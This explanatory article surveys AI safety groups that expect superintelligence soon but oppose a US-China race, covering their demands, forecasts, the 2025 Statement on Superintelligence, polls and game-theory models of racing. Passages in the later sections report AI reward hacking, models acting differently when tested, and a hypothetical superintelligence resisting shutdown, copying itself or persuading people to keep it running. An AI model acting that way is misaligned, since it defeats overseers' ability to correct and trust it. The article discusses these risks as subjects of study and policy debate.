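# AI safety advocates who expect superintelligence soon and oppose racing China to build it

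## Who expects superintelligence soon and still opposes a race with China?

Superintelligence means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It does not exist yet, but several of the largest AI companies are trying to build it, and some of the people who follow the field most closely expect them to succeed within a few years. Many in Washington conclude that the United States must build it before China does. A smaller group, mostly AI safety researchers and campaigners, expects much the same but concludes that neither country should race. They want the two governments to agree to stop or slow the work.

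In this debate, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level, and a short timeline puts that level within a few years. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Developers train a modern system on data, reward some behaviour over other behaviour, and then test the result, rather than writing its goals by hand. A system can therefore pass its tests and still be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its developers never wanted. A misaligned chatbot can do limited harm, but the fear is that nobody could correct a misaligned superintelligence or switch it off.

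Predictions that superintelligence will arrive soon usually rest on the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI to build more capable AI, which then speeds up the next round. Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AIs already write almost all the code at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and that these companies are starting to train AIs to do the rest of the research. People at the companies now manage AI employees. If AIs take over the research too, Kokotajlo said, people will be more like the board of a company whose entire staff is AI, and will depend on the AIs' own explanations to know what is going on.

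A forecast like that makes people want to race. If superintelligence were thirty years away, a lead of a few months over China would matter little, and diplomats would have time to negotiate. If it is two years away, those months could decide which country gets it first, and that country might use it to pull further ahead in science, industry and weapons. A treaty looks too slow on that timeline. China hawks, who put staying ahead of China in AI before other aims of AI policy, reason roughly this way, and officials in Beijing can make the same argument about the United States. Analysts interviewed for CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warned that the two countries risk driving humanity "off a cliff".

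### Halt, pace or race

Halting (or pausing) means stopping the development of more capable AI, for a time or until stated conditions are met. Pacing means slowing development without stopping it. Racing means trying to build more capable AI before a rival does, under pressure to accept more risk. Someone can want a halt without objecting to the AI that people already use, and most of the groups below say they do not object to it.

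Some opponents of a race want to halt the development of superintelligence, others want to pace it, and some would accept either. They also disagree about how long a halt should last and whether one country or company should go first.

### The groups and their demands

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, holds the starkest view. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They mean the title literally for any superintelligence built with anything like present methods, whether the builder is American or Chinese. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement that its governance team wrote in November 2025 describes the race as a coordination problem. No state gains from building a machine that escapes its control, but AI brings real benefits short of that point, and no state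 wants to fall behind. MIRI therefore asks the United States and China to promise first that they will neither develop superintelligence nor let anyone on their territory do so, and then to bring in other countries. The halt would have no end date, and MIRI wants to use the time for research into how to design superintelligence safely.

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023 and now has national branches, wants a worldwide pause under a treaty. PauseAI Deutschland argued in *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) that development of the most powerful systems should stop until safety and democratic control can be guaranteed. The branches take this demand to their own governments. PauseAI DC's *DC March for an AI Treaty* went from the Capitol to the State Department to ask the department to open treaty negotiations. The British branch wants an international AI safety agency to supervise the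 pause.

Stop AI, a San Francisco group that practises civil disobedience and has blockaded OpenAI's offices, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence rather than a pause. It is separate from Stop The AI Race, which led the marches of November 2026. ControlAI, in London, works mostly with legislators, asking them to prohibit superintelligence at home and seek an international ban. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, popularised the idea of a pause in March 2023 with an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also organised the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which calls for a prohibition that would be lifted only under certain conditions.

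The AI Futures Project is a small research non-profit that has mainly done forecasting. Kokotajlo, who leads it, used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. His colleagues include Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and Thomas Larsen, who did safety research at MIRI before founding the Center for AI Policy. In July 2026, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) described a future in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence until 2040. AI keeps improving in that future, under limits that governments negotiate, so the plan is closer to pacing than to the indefinite halt that MIRI wants. In August the project published tentative proposals for domestic regulation, titled *How to pace the US frontier*.

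### When they expect superintelligence

MIRI gives no date for superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares also decline to name a year, and hold that the outcome is much easier to predict. The year hardly matters to their argument, because if superintelligence would kill everyone whenever it came, a longer timeline would only leave more time to arrange the ban. PauseAI Deutschland also gives no year in its call for a treaty.

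The AI Futures Project, by contrast, publishes forecasts, revises them every few months and grades the old ones. Its best-known work is the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), released on 3 April 2025 after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research while a Chinese rival trails close behind. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their strongest system is misaligned, and the story splits over whether the company presses on or returns to a weaker system that it understands better. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain presses on for fear of losing its lead, and the AI eventually kills off humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, it steps back and builds a system it can trust, and the United States still reaches superintelligence first. The group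 wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same premises. It did not recommend either ending. *AI 2040*, which it does recommend, goes much further than the slowdown ending.

When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can do. Many readers took the title as a firm prediction, but the authors' medians, the dates by which they thought arrival as likely as not, were somewhat later because they gave a good deal of weight to much slower progress. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's dates had been close to Kokotajlo's own median when the writing began.

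The forecasts then moved later, then earlier again. By the end of 2025 Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding, the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for programming, was late 2029. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in the scenario's first year had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. In April 2026 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's coding median forward to mid-2028, mainly because the length of programming task that AI could complete was doubling roughly every four months instead of every five and a half. The July scenario, *AI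 2040*, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments do nothing decisive. In August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly, and on 30 September Kokotajlo told the Senate that he saw about a 50 per cent chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028.

Six weeks later the group revised its forecast again, this time by much more. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They mean roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, and better than top experts at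 virtually every task, would arrive before 2028, which is close to superintelligence but not quite the same.

They changed their minds mainly because of an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even in the most aggressive version of their own model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent. Simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, while their full model, updated with the new speed-up, gave a median of February 2027.

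METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up, and a figure at the low end would make a much weaker case for 2027. The estimate also covers only one company. The forecasters published in haste and could not settle why their earlier model had gone wrong. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions. Their forecast shifted this far in six weeks, and it could shift back. But the group has moved its dates in both directions as evidence came in, which is some reason to think it is not simply arguing for a year it chose in advance.

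The new date made the group's advice more urgent, but the group still doesn't recommend racing. Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause or substantially slow their most advanced work, ideally through an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to align the systems this work would produce, and that China could probably steal the methods for building them anyway.

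### The marches of November 2026

Stop The AI Race, founded by the San Francisco activist Michaël Trazzi, first aimed its protests at companies. When announcing one march, it demanded that every AI lab's chief executive publicly commit to pausing the most advanced AI development if every other lab does the same. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would be open to such a pause, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had suggested that the two of them could work something out if nobody else were competing. The demand drew in people such as the novelist Robin Sloan, who walked from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's on 11 July and wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would not have joined a march against AI in general. Hunter's *Photos* (2026), published by the local news site Mission Local, reported that hundreds of people took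 part that day.

On Saturday 14 November 2026, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters to ask Donald Trump and Xi Jinping for a treaty banning superintelligence. The two leaders were about to meet in Shenzhen at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The crowd count comes from Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026), a Greek report that draws on the news agency AFP. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer who was there, explained that they were appealing to governments because OpenAI would take the lead if only Anthropic slowed down, and China would if only the United States did.

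In Paris, the organisers used the march's route to make the same point. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA* lists a start near the American embassy on the Place de la Concorde, a walk along the Seine to a rally near the Chinese embassy, and a finish at the Trocadéro, where the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A week before the march, Boero (2026) reported in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* that Pause IA, the French counterpart of PauseAI, had called it. Stop The AI Race helped to organise it. The organisers also announced marches in New York and Washington for the same day.

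These crowds are small for such a large demand, and fewer people turned out in San Francisco in November than in July. About 90 people came to PauseAI Deutschland's rally at the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin on 1 November, the day before the German government's digital summit opened. But the groups do not rely on rallies alone. PauseAI Deutschland has 15 local groups, has been in contact with more than 100 parliamentary offices since January, and has collected the signatures of 153 professors, including the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, for an appeal for an AI safety agreement. It wants the German government to start the negotiations itself, together with other EU members and partners such as Britain, rather than wait for Trump and Xi.

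## What did the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence ask for, and who signed it?

Far more people have signed the Statement on Superintelligence than have marched. The Future of Life Institute released the one-sentence statement on 22 October 2025. Its signers "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only with broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and with "strong public buy-in".

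The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to build superintelligence, according to the introduction on its signing page. When an opinion is common knowledge, each person who holds it knows that the others do too, and may speak up more readily as a result.

Scientists would have to agree in advance that superintelligence could be developed safely, so a company could not build one first and then point to its good behaviour. The public could keep the prohibition in place even if every scientist were satisfied. Neither condition has a date attached, and the statement doesn't specify how broad the consensus or how strong the buy-in must be, so the prohibition might end within a few years or never.

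### The two letters of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for an immediate pause of at least six months on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* puts the number of signatures at 31,810, including Elon Musk's. According to The Decoder, the letter made headlines but had no effect on the industry's pace.

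Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It commits nobody to any action, which probably made it easier for company leaders to sign. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it. Meta's leaders did not, as the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* pointed out.

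The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) places the 2025 Statement between the two in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He had declined to sign the pause letter but signed the other two texts. He reads the Statement as forbidding any step with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence under anything like present conditions, while leaving ordinary AI alone. He added that its loudest critics do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so on their own view a reasonable version of the prohibition would barely affect the industry for now.

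That is a fair reply to someone who thinks superintelligence is far off, but it is less reassuring to people who expect it soon, because if they are right, the prohibition could soon start to restrict the leading companies.

### The signers

The statement launched with just over 700 signatures, according to the news agency AFP in RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025). The total passed 15,000 the same day. A Center for AI Safety newsletter soon reported more than 50,000, and the Future of Life Institute published *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* within about a month of the launch. Growth then slowed sharply. In July 2026 the counter on the signing page stood at 71,390, including 5,000 signatures from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

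A list of open letters on the Future of Life Institute's main website showed a much higher figure, 134,015, in June 2026. The lower number is safer to use because it comes from the page that collects the signatures. Neither total measures expert opinion, since members of the public can also sign, with an email check and filters for spam and duplicates.

The prominent signatories matter more than the total number. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much to create modern AI, both signed, as did Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. Signatories from the American right included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. The institute also counted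 eight Nobel laureates and seven former members of Congress. The launch release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, adds evangelical leaders, the Vatican's adviser on AI, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The institute's website now dates the release to March 2026. According to The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, Reuters took Bannon's and Beck's signatures as a sign of growing unease about AI among conservatives.

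Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed, but the heads of those companies did not. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* contrasted this with 2023, when Altman and Amodei signed the extinction statement. Altman did not sign the 2025 statement even though he had said only a month before its launch that superintelligence could arrive within five years.

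At least two well-known Chinese scientists signed. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, runs an AI research institute at Tsinghua. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) reported that Zhang had also signed the 2023 extinction statement, with Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and Zeng has told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites both remarks.

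Zeng discussed the Statement with a commentator from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, in an interview that China Daily published as *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry". In April 2026 he and Xue Lan, another Tsinghua professor, appeared on Capitol Hill with Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, to call for cooperation on existential risk. Senator Bernie Sanders chaired the meeting, and I-AIIG (2026), the Tsinghua institute that Xue heads, published an account of it. These are senior people with access to officials, but a scientist's signature does not commit the Chinese government.

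### What a signature shows

The Statement does not mention any country, treaty, deadline or means of enforcement. Its only reference to time is in the introduction, where the institute notes that many leading companies aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade. A month earlier, during the UN General Assembly, other campaigners had asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026.

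Signing the statement does not show that someone expects superintelligence soon or favours a deal with Beijing. Someone who thinks superintelligence is fifty years away could sign, and so could someone who wants the United States to outcompete China in every other kind of AI. That surely helped bring Bannon and Rice onto the same list. MIRI's Nate Soares would have written a different text but signed anyway rather than quarrel over small differences.

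The signers disagree about how much they asked for. The statement uses the word "prohibition", but Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

Some signers addressed the race directly. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, hoped that the American and Chinese governments were listening. He wrote that neither country would win by creating a system far more intelligent than people when it clearly had no way to control it. Harris thought an agreement was possible because, by his account, Xi Jinping had personally asked for one with Joe Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, wrote that developing superintelligence under "intense competitive pressures", with anything like today's understanding, "would be insane". Walter Kim, president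 of the National Association of Evangelicals, took a milder position. He warned against a race "without clear and morally informed parameters", which leaves open whether a race with such parameters would be acceptable.

### The poll

The institute released a poll alongside the Statement to show that the public agreed. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. In its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 64 per cent were "not bought in" to developing superhuman AI under current conditions. This group included the 30 per cent who thought nobody should ever develop it and the roughly 34 per cent who would allow it only after someone had confirmed that it could be made safe and controlled. Another 16 per cent were in favour, and the firm classed 16 per cent as ambiguous.

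The organisers sometimes overstated these results. The launch release presented the 64 per cent as people who wanted to wait for scientific agreement on safety, although nearly half of them had rejected superhuman AI outright. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) does mention both groups. Tegmark went further than the release and announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5 per cent who wanted development "as quickly as possible". That count includes the ambiguous group and about 11 per cent who were content to leave superhuman AI to normal business processes.

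The wording may also have affected the answers. Bryson Gillette first described superhuman AI to respondents and told them that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. It also told them that proponents expected "enormous benefits" and critics "extreme risks". That is reasonably balanced, but many respondents were probably hearing of the idea for the first time. They were reacting to a short briefing, and a few weeks of argument about China might change their answers.

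When the firm listed possible reasons for building superhuman AI, 59 per cent of respondents called competing with other countries a good reason and 19 per cent called it a bad one. Since 64 per cent wanted to hold back on building it, at least 23 per cent must have wanted to hold back while also seeing competition as a good reason to build. The 64 per cent figure doesn't show what these people would choose if China pressed ahead.

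### Objections to the text

Critics mostly attacked the Statement for what it left out. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it counterproductive and silly. As Mowshowitz relays his argument, only global coordination could stop somebody from building superintelligence soon after it becomes possible, but enough coordination to do that would create a global organisation with essentially unchecked power, which Ball thinks is worse. On this view, people sign happily because nobody has shown them the policy they would be supporting. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI at the time, endorsed the criticism and called the text a "Stop AI" letter.

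Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that people can establish that they share a goal before working out specific plans. He also asked why even Ball's version of enforcement would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark compared the Statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters, he said, were right to demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

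Ball has the stronger argument on enforcement. A ban on child labour protects a country's own children whatever its neighbours do, but a country that bans superintelligence is still exposed to one built abroad. The comparison is still a fair reply to the objection that nobody should sign before the details exist. MIRI's draft agreement, published the next month, was one attempt to supply those details.

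Superintelligence is harder to define than Tegmark's reply suggests. The signing page defines it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the launch release lowers this to "most". A system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and research but was poor at other tasks might meet the release's definition but not the Statement's. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) used a third version, "vastly more capable than humans". A regulator would also have to act before a developer finished the system, when nobody could yet measure its abilities.

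Another issue is who would judge the consensus. Ball said he would have stayed silent if the Statement had simply rejected superintelligence forever. The "until proven safe" part worried him because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who had signed the Statement as "basically common sense" and assumed its drafters had added the conditions to win over people like Ball.

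Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. The Statement does not specify who would decide what level is acceptable. Respondents to the institute's poll most often chose international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, followed closely by national regulators.

The named critics said less about the condition requiring public support. A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether the printing press, cars or television would have met that condition, and suspected it was an excuse to block AI more or less forever. Supporters can reply that none of those inventions threatened to escape human control, but that persuades only people who already accept the danger.

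### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

On 4 March 2026 a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute followed the Statement with a much longer document. Its members drafted 33 principles in a series of workshops and ratified them in New Orleans (Hardin, 2026, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*). One principle, headed "No Superintelligence Race", repeats the Statement's prohibition and both conditions almost word for word.

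Other principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) are more concrete than anything in the Statement. They would require an off-switch for powerful systems and forbid designs that let AI copy itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown. A regulator could check for these features without first deciding whether a system was superintelligent. The ban on autonomous self-improvement would also cover the automated AI research that short timelines depend on, at least where no human directs it.

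Bannon, Rice, Bengio and Russell endorsed the declaration, along with leading figures from MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI. Other endorsers included the conservative Institute for Family Studies and trade unions such as the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Many of the declaration's 33 principles concern children, jobs, privacy and the legal liability of AI companies, so endorsing it is even weaker evidence of someone's views on superintelligence than signing the Statement on Superintelligence. None of the principles concerns China or a treaty. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published with the declaration, 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe.

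A later petition, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, does call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Popular YouTube creators lead the campaign behind it, and the Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signers' names to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026.

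## Why would a race be dangerous even for the country that wins it?

Opponents of a race think the winner might build a superintelligence that nobody controls, while calls to beat China usually assume that whoever builds superintelligence first will control it. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) imagines rival cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before an enemy can get one. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. Grace argues that people can race hard even when doing so doesn't serve their interests, including their selfish ones.

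### Three premises

These advocates argue that the winner of a race would have the most powerful system in the world and be unable to control it. They reason that nobody can yet reliably align a superintelligence, and that a misaligned one would obey no government, including the one that paid for it. They also argue that rivalry leaves developers less time to test their systems and fix the faults they find.

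*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defends the premise about alignment by pointing to the way developers train AI. Trainers mostly cannot see why a system behaves well, and many different goals would produce the same good behaviour. Capable systems also earn rewards in ways their developers never intended. As evidence that AIs already knowingly break rules to get a reward, the paper cites the investigations that OpenAI and METR published in August 2026, after a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. It adds that the most advanced models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adjust their behaviour, which makes a good test result less reassuring.

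A superintelligence could disobey without malice. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, more resources and no risk of a shutdown, so a system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with engineers who flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam, even though they have nothing against ants. They also doubt that anyone could just switch a superintelligence off, because it could copy itself across the internet or talk people into leaving it on. An American system with the wrong goals would be no more likely to obey Washington than a Chinese one.

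A country racing to build superintelligence has less time for alignment research and a reason to move money and people from safety to capability. It will also tend to keep its work secret, which makes it harder to debate the risks in public or share safety research with the other side. The least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues mention a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. This account is plausible, but they don't measure how much competition has reduced testing.

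The argument depends most on its premise about alignment. If developers could reliably align a superintelligence, even a hurried winner would control what it built, and only the more familiar dangers would remain. MIRI's governance researchers list two of these, geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious actors, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). If alignment is far out of reach, even a careful company with no rivals would be in danger, and the race would only bring the disaster forward. Rivalry matters most to people who think alignment is hard but possible given enough time.

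The evidence about alignment is worrying but not conclusive. It comes from systems that are much weaker than a superintelligence and that people can still correct, and nobody knows how well it applies to a superintelligence. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who thought it hard to be very confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Their own case rests on how bad the worst outcome could be. If that outcome is extinction, even people who think it unlikely have a reason to avoid it.

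### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how sensible competitors can end up taking enormous risks. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, set by chance between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI, so every precaution slows a team down. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

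A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. With no enmity, a team doesn't care who succeeds. When *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival, so its expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The expected gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

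When μ = 1, a team that abandons every precaution gains as much as the gap between the strongest possible team and the weakest. Two teams with maximum enmity then face a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and five such teams face an 80 per cent chance. If the enmity between two teams falls by half, their risk falls to zero.

Better information can also make the race more dangerous. With μ = 2 and two bitter rivals, the formulas give no risk if neither knows anything about capabilities, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each also knows the other's. A leader that knows the runner-up's capabilities takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so it can be completely safe if it is far enough ahead but takes almost no precautions if the two are nearly level.

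Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions. Adding teams lowers the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Full information can also be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little. The researchers also note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

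The model shows how competition could raise the risk, but it does not show whether a halt would be better, because it assumes that some team always builds the AI and that no team can choose to stop. Comparing a race with a halt also requires deciding how good or bad each would be.

### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The next month, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that the main assumptions behind this kind of proposal, if true, make racing extremely dangerous. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

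One danger is that the race could start a war. A superintelligence that gave decisive superiority would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so China would have good reason to stop an American project before it finished. It might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this risk, none of which supports racing. China might not understand what is at stake, in which case there would be no rival to race. The project might stay secret, though that is unlikely for something so large. Or China might expect to win, which would mean the race was so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

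Espionage creates a similar problem, since Chinese spies could shrink the American lead by stealing the work, but keeping them out would give China more reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues take the risk of war seriously but are less sure that governments would start one. They suggest that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence.

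Katzke and Futerman argue that a country could gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved extremely fast, because otherwise other countries would keep up or step in. Such fast improvement would also give developers the least time to replace control methods that had worked on weaker systems. And losing control of a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be exceptionally bad. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general.

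Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could harm the country that won. The company, project leader or security officials who controlled it would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China. A coup would be much easier, and democracy would depend on the goodwill of a few people. This risk weakens the argument for racing to save democracy from an authoritarian rival.

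The argument is much stronger against people who expect a sudden and decisive victory than against people who want the United States to stay ahead because they expect AI to gradually make it richer and stronger. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and say that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman also think the United States and China are in a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. They reject the idea that it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine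 chance that its rival will too.

But they also give an example in which racing looks sensible. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and it regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as losing control. It will then accept a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe to avoid a 20 per cent risk of something equally bad. An agreement that cut the risk of Chinese dominance to below 10 per cent would reverse the choice.

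### Tegmark on a democratic coalition

Some supporters of a race want a coalition of democracies to win it, rather than the United States alone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed that such a coalition develop AI quickly, gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that support it. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute attacked this plan in a 2024 essay, *The Hopium Wars*. He expects China to respond by racing too, and both sides to cut corners. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because both sides lose terribly if either reaches the finish line, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

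His reason is that people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He argues that most alignment work teaches chatbots not to say harmful things, rather than making sure they don't want harmful things. He compares this work to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other software, and thought research on controlling such hybrids was still primitive.

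Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling superintelligence, and said he would not believe a company that claimed to have a secret one. Even a company that lost the race would want the winner to keep control of its AI, so a company with a working plan would have reason to share it. This is a good reason to doubt claims of secret solutions, although a company might keep a partial solution to itself for commercial reasons.

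He would rather have countries develop "tool AI", which people can control and which helps with specific goals, such as finding drugs or driving cars. Each country would set safety standards for AI, as it does for medicines and aircraft. Developers of AGI would have to show with numbers that it was safe enough. He gives the example of nuclear reactors, whose approval requires a meltdown risk below 0.0001 per cent a year. The standards would cover development as well as sale, because the danger could begin before a system's release.

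Tegmark thinks the United States and China would each adopt these rules out of self-interest and then press other countries to follow. If he is right, neither needs to trust the other at the start. But his argument holds only if each country is better off holding back even while the other races.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a country values winning a race safely at 1, a rival's safe victory at 0.3, a halt by both sides at 0.8 and a catastrophe at 0. Suppose also that if both race, each is equally likely to win. These values and the levels of risk below are invented.

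| Risk if one races / if both race | If the rival halts | If the rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.2 | Race 0.90, halt 0.80 | Race 0.52, halt 0.27 | Race either way |
| 0.5 / 0.6 | Race 0.50, halt 0.80 | Race 0.26, halt 0.15 | Do what the rival does |
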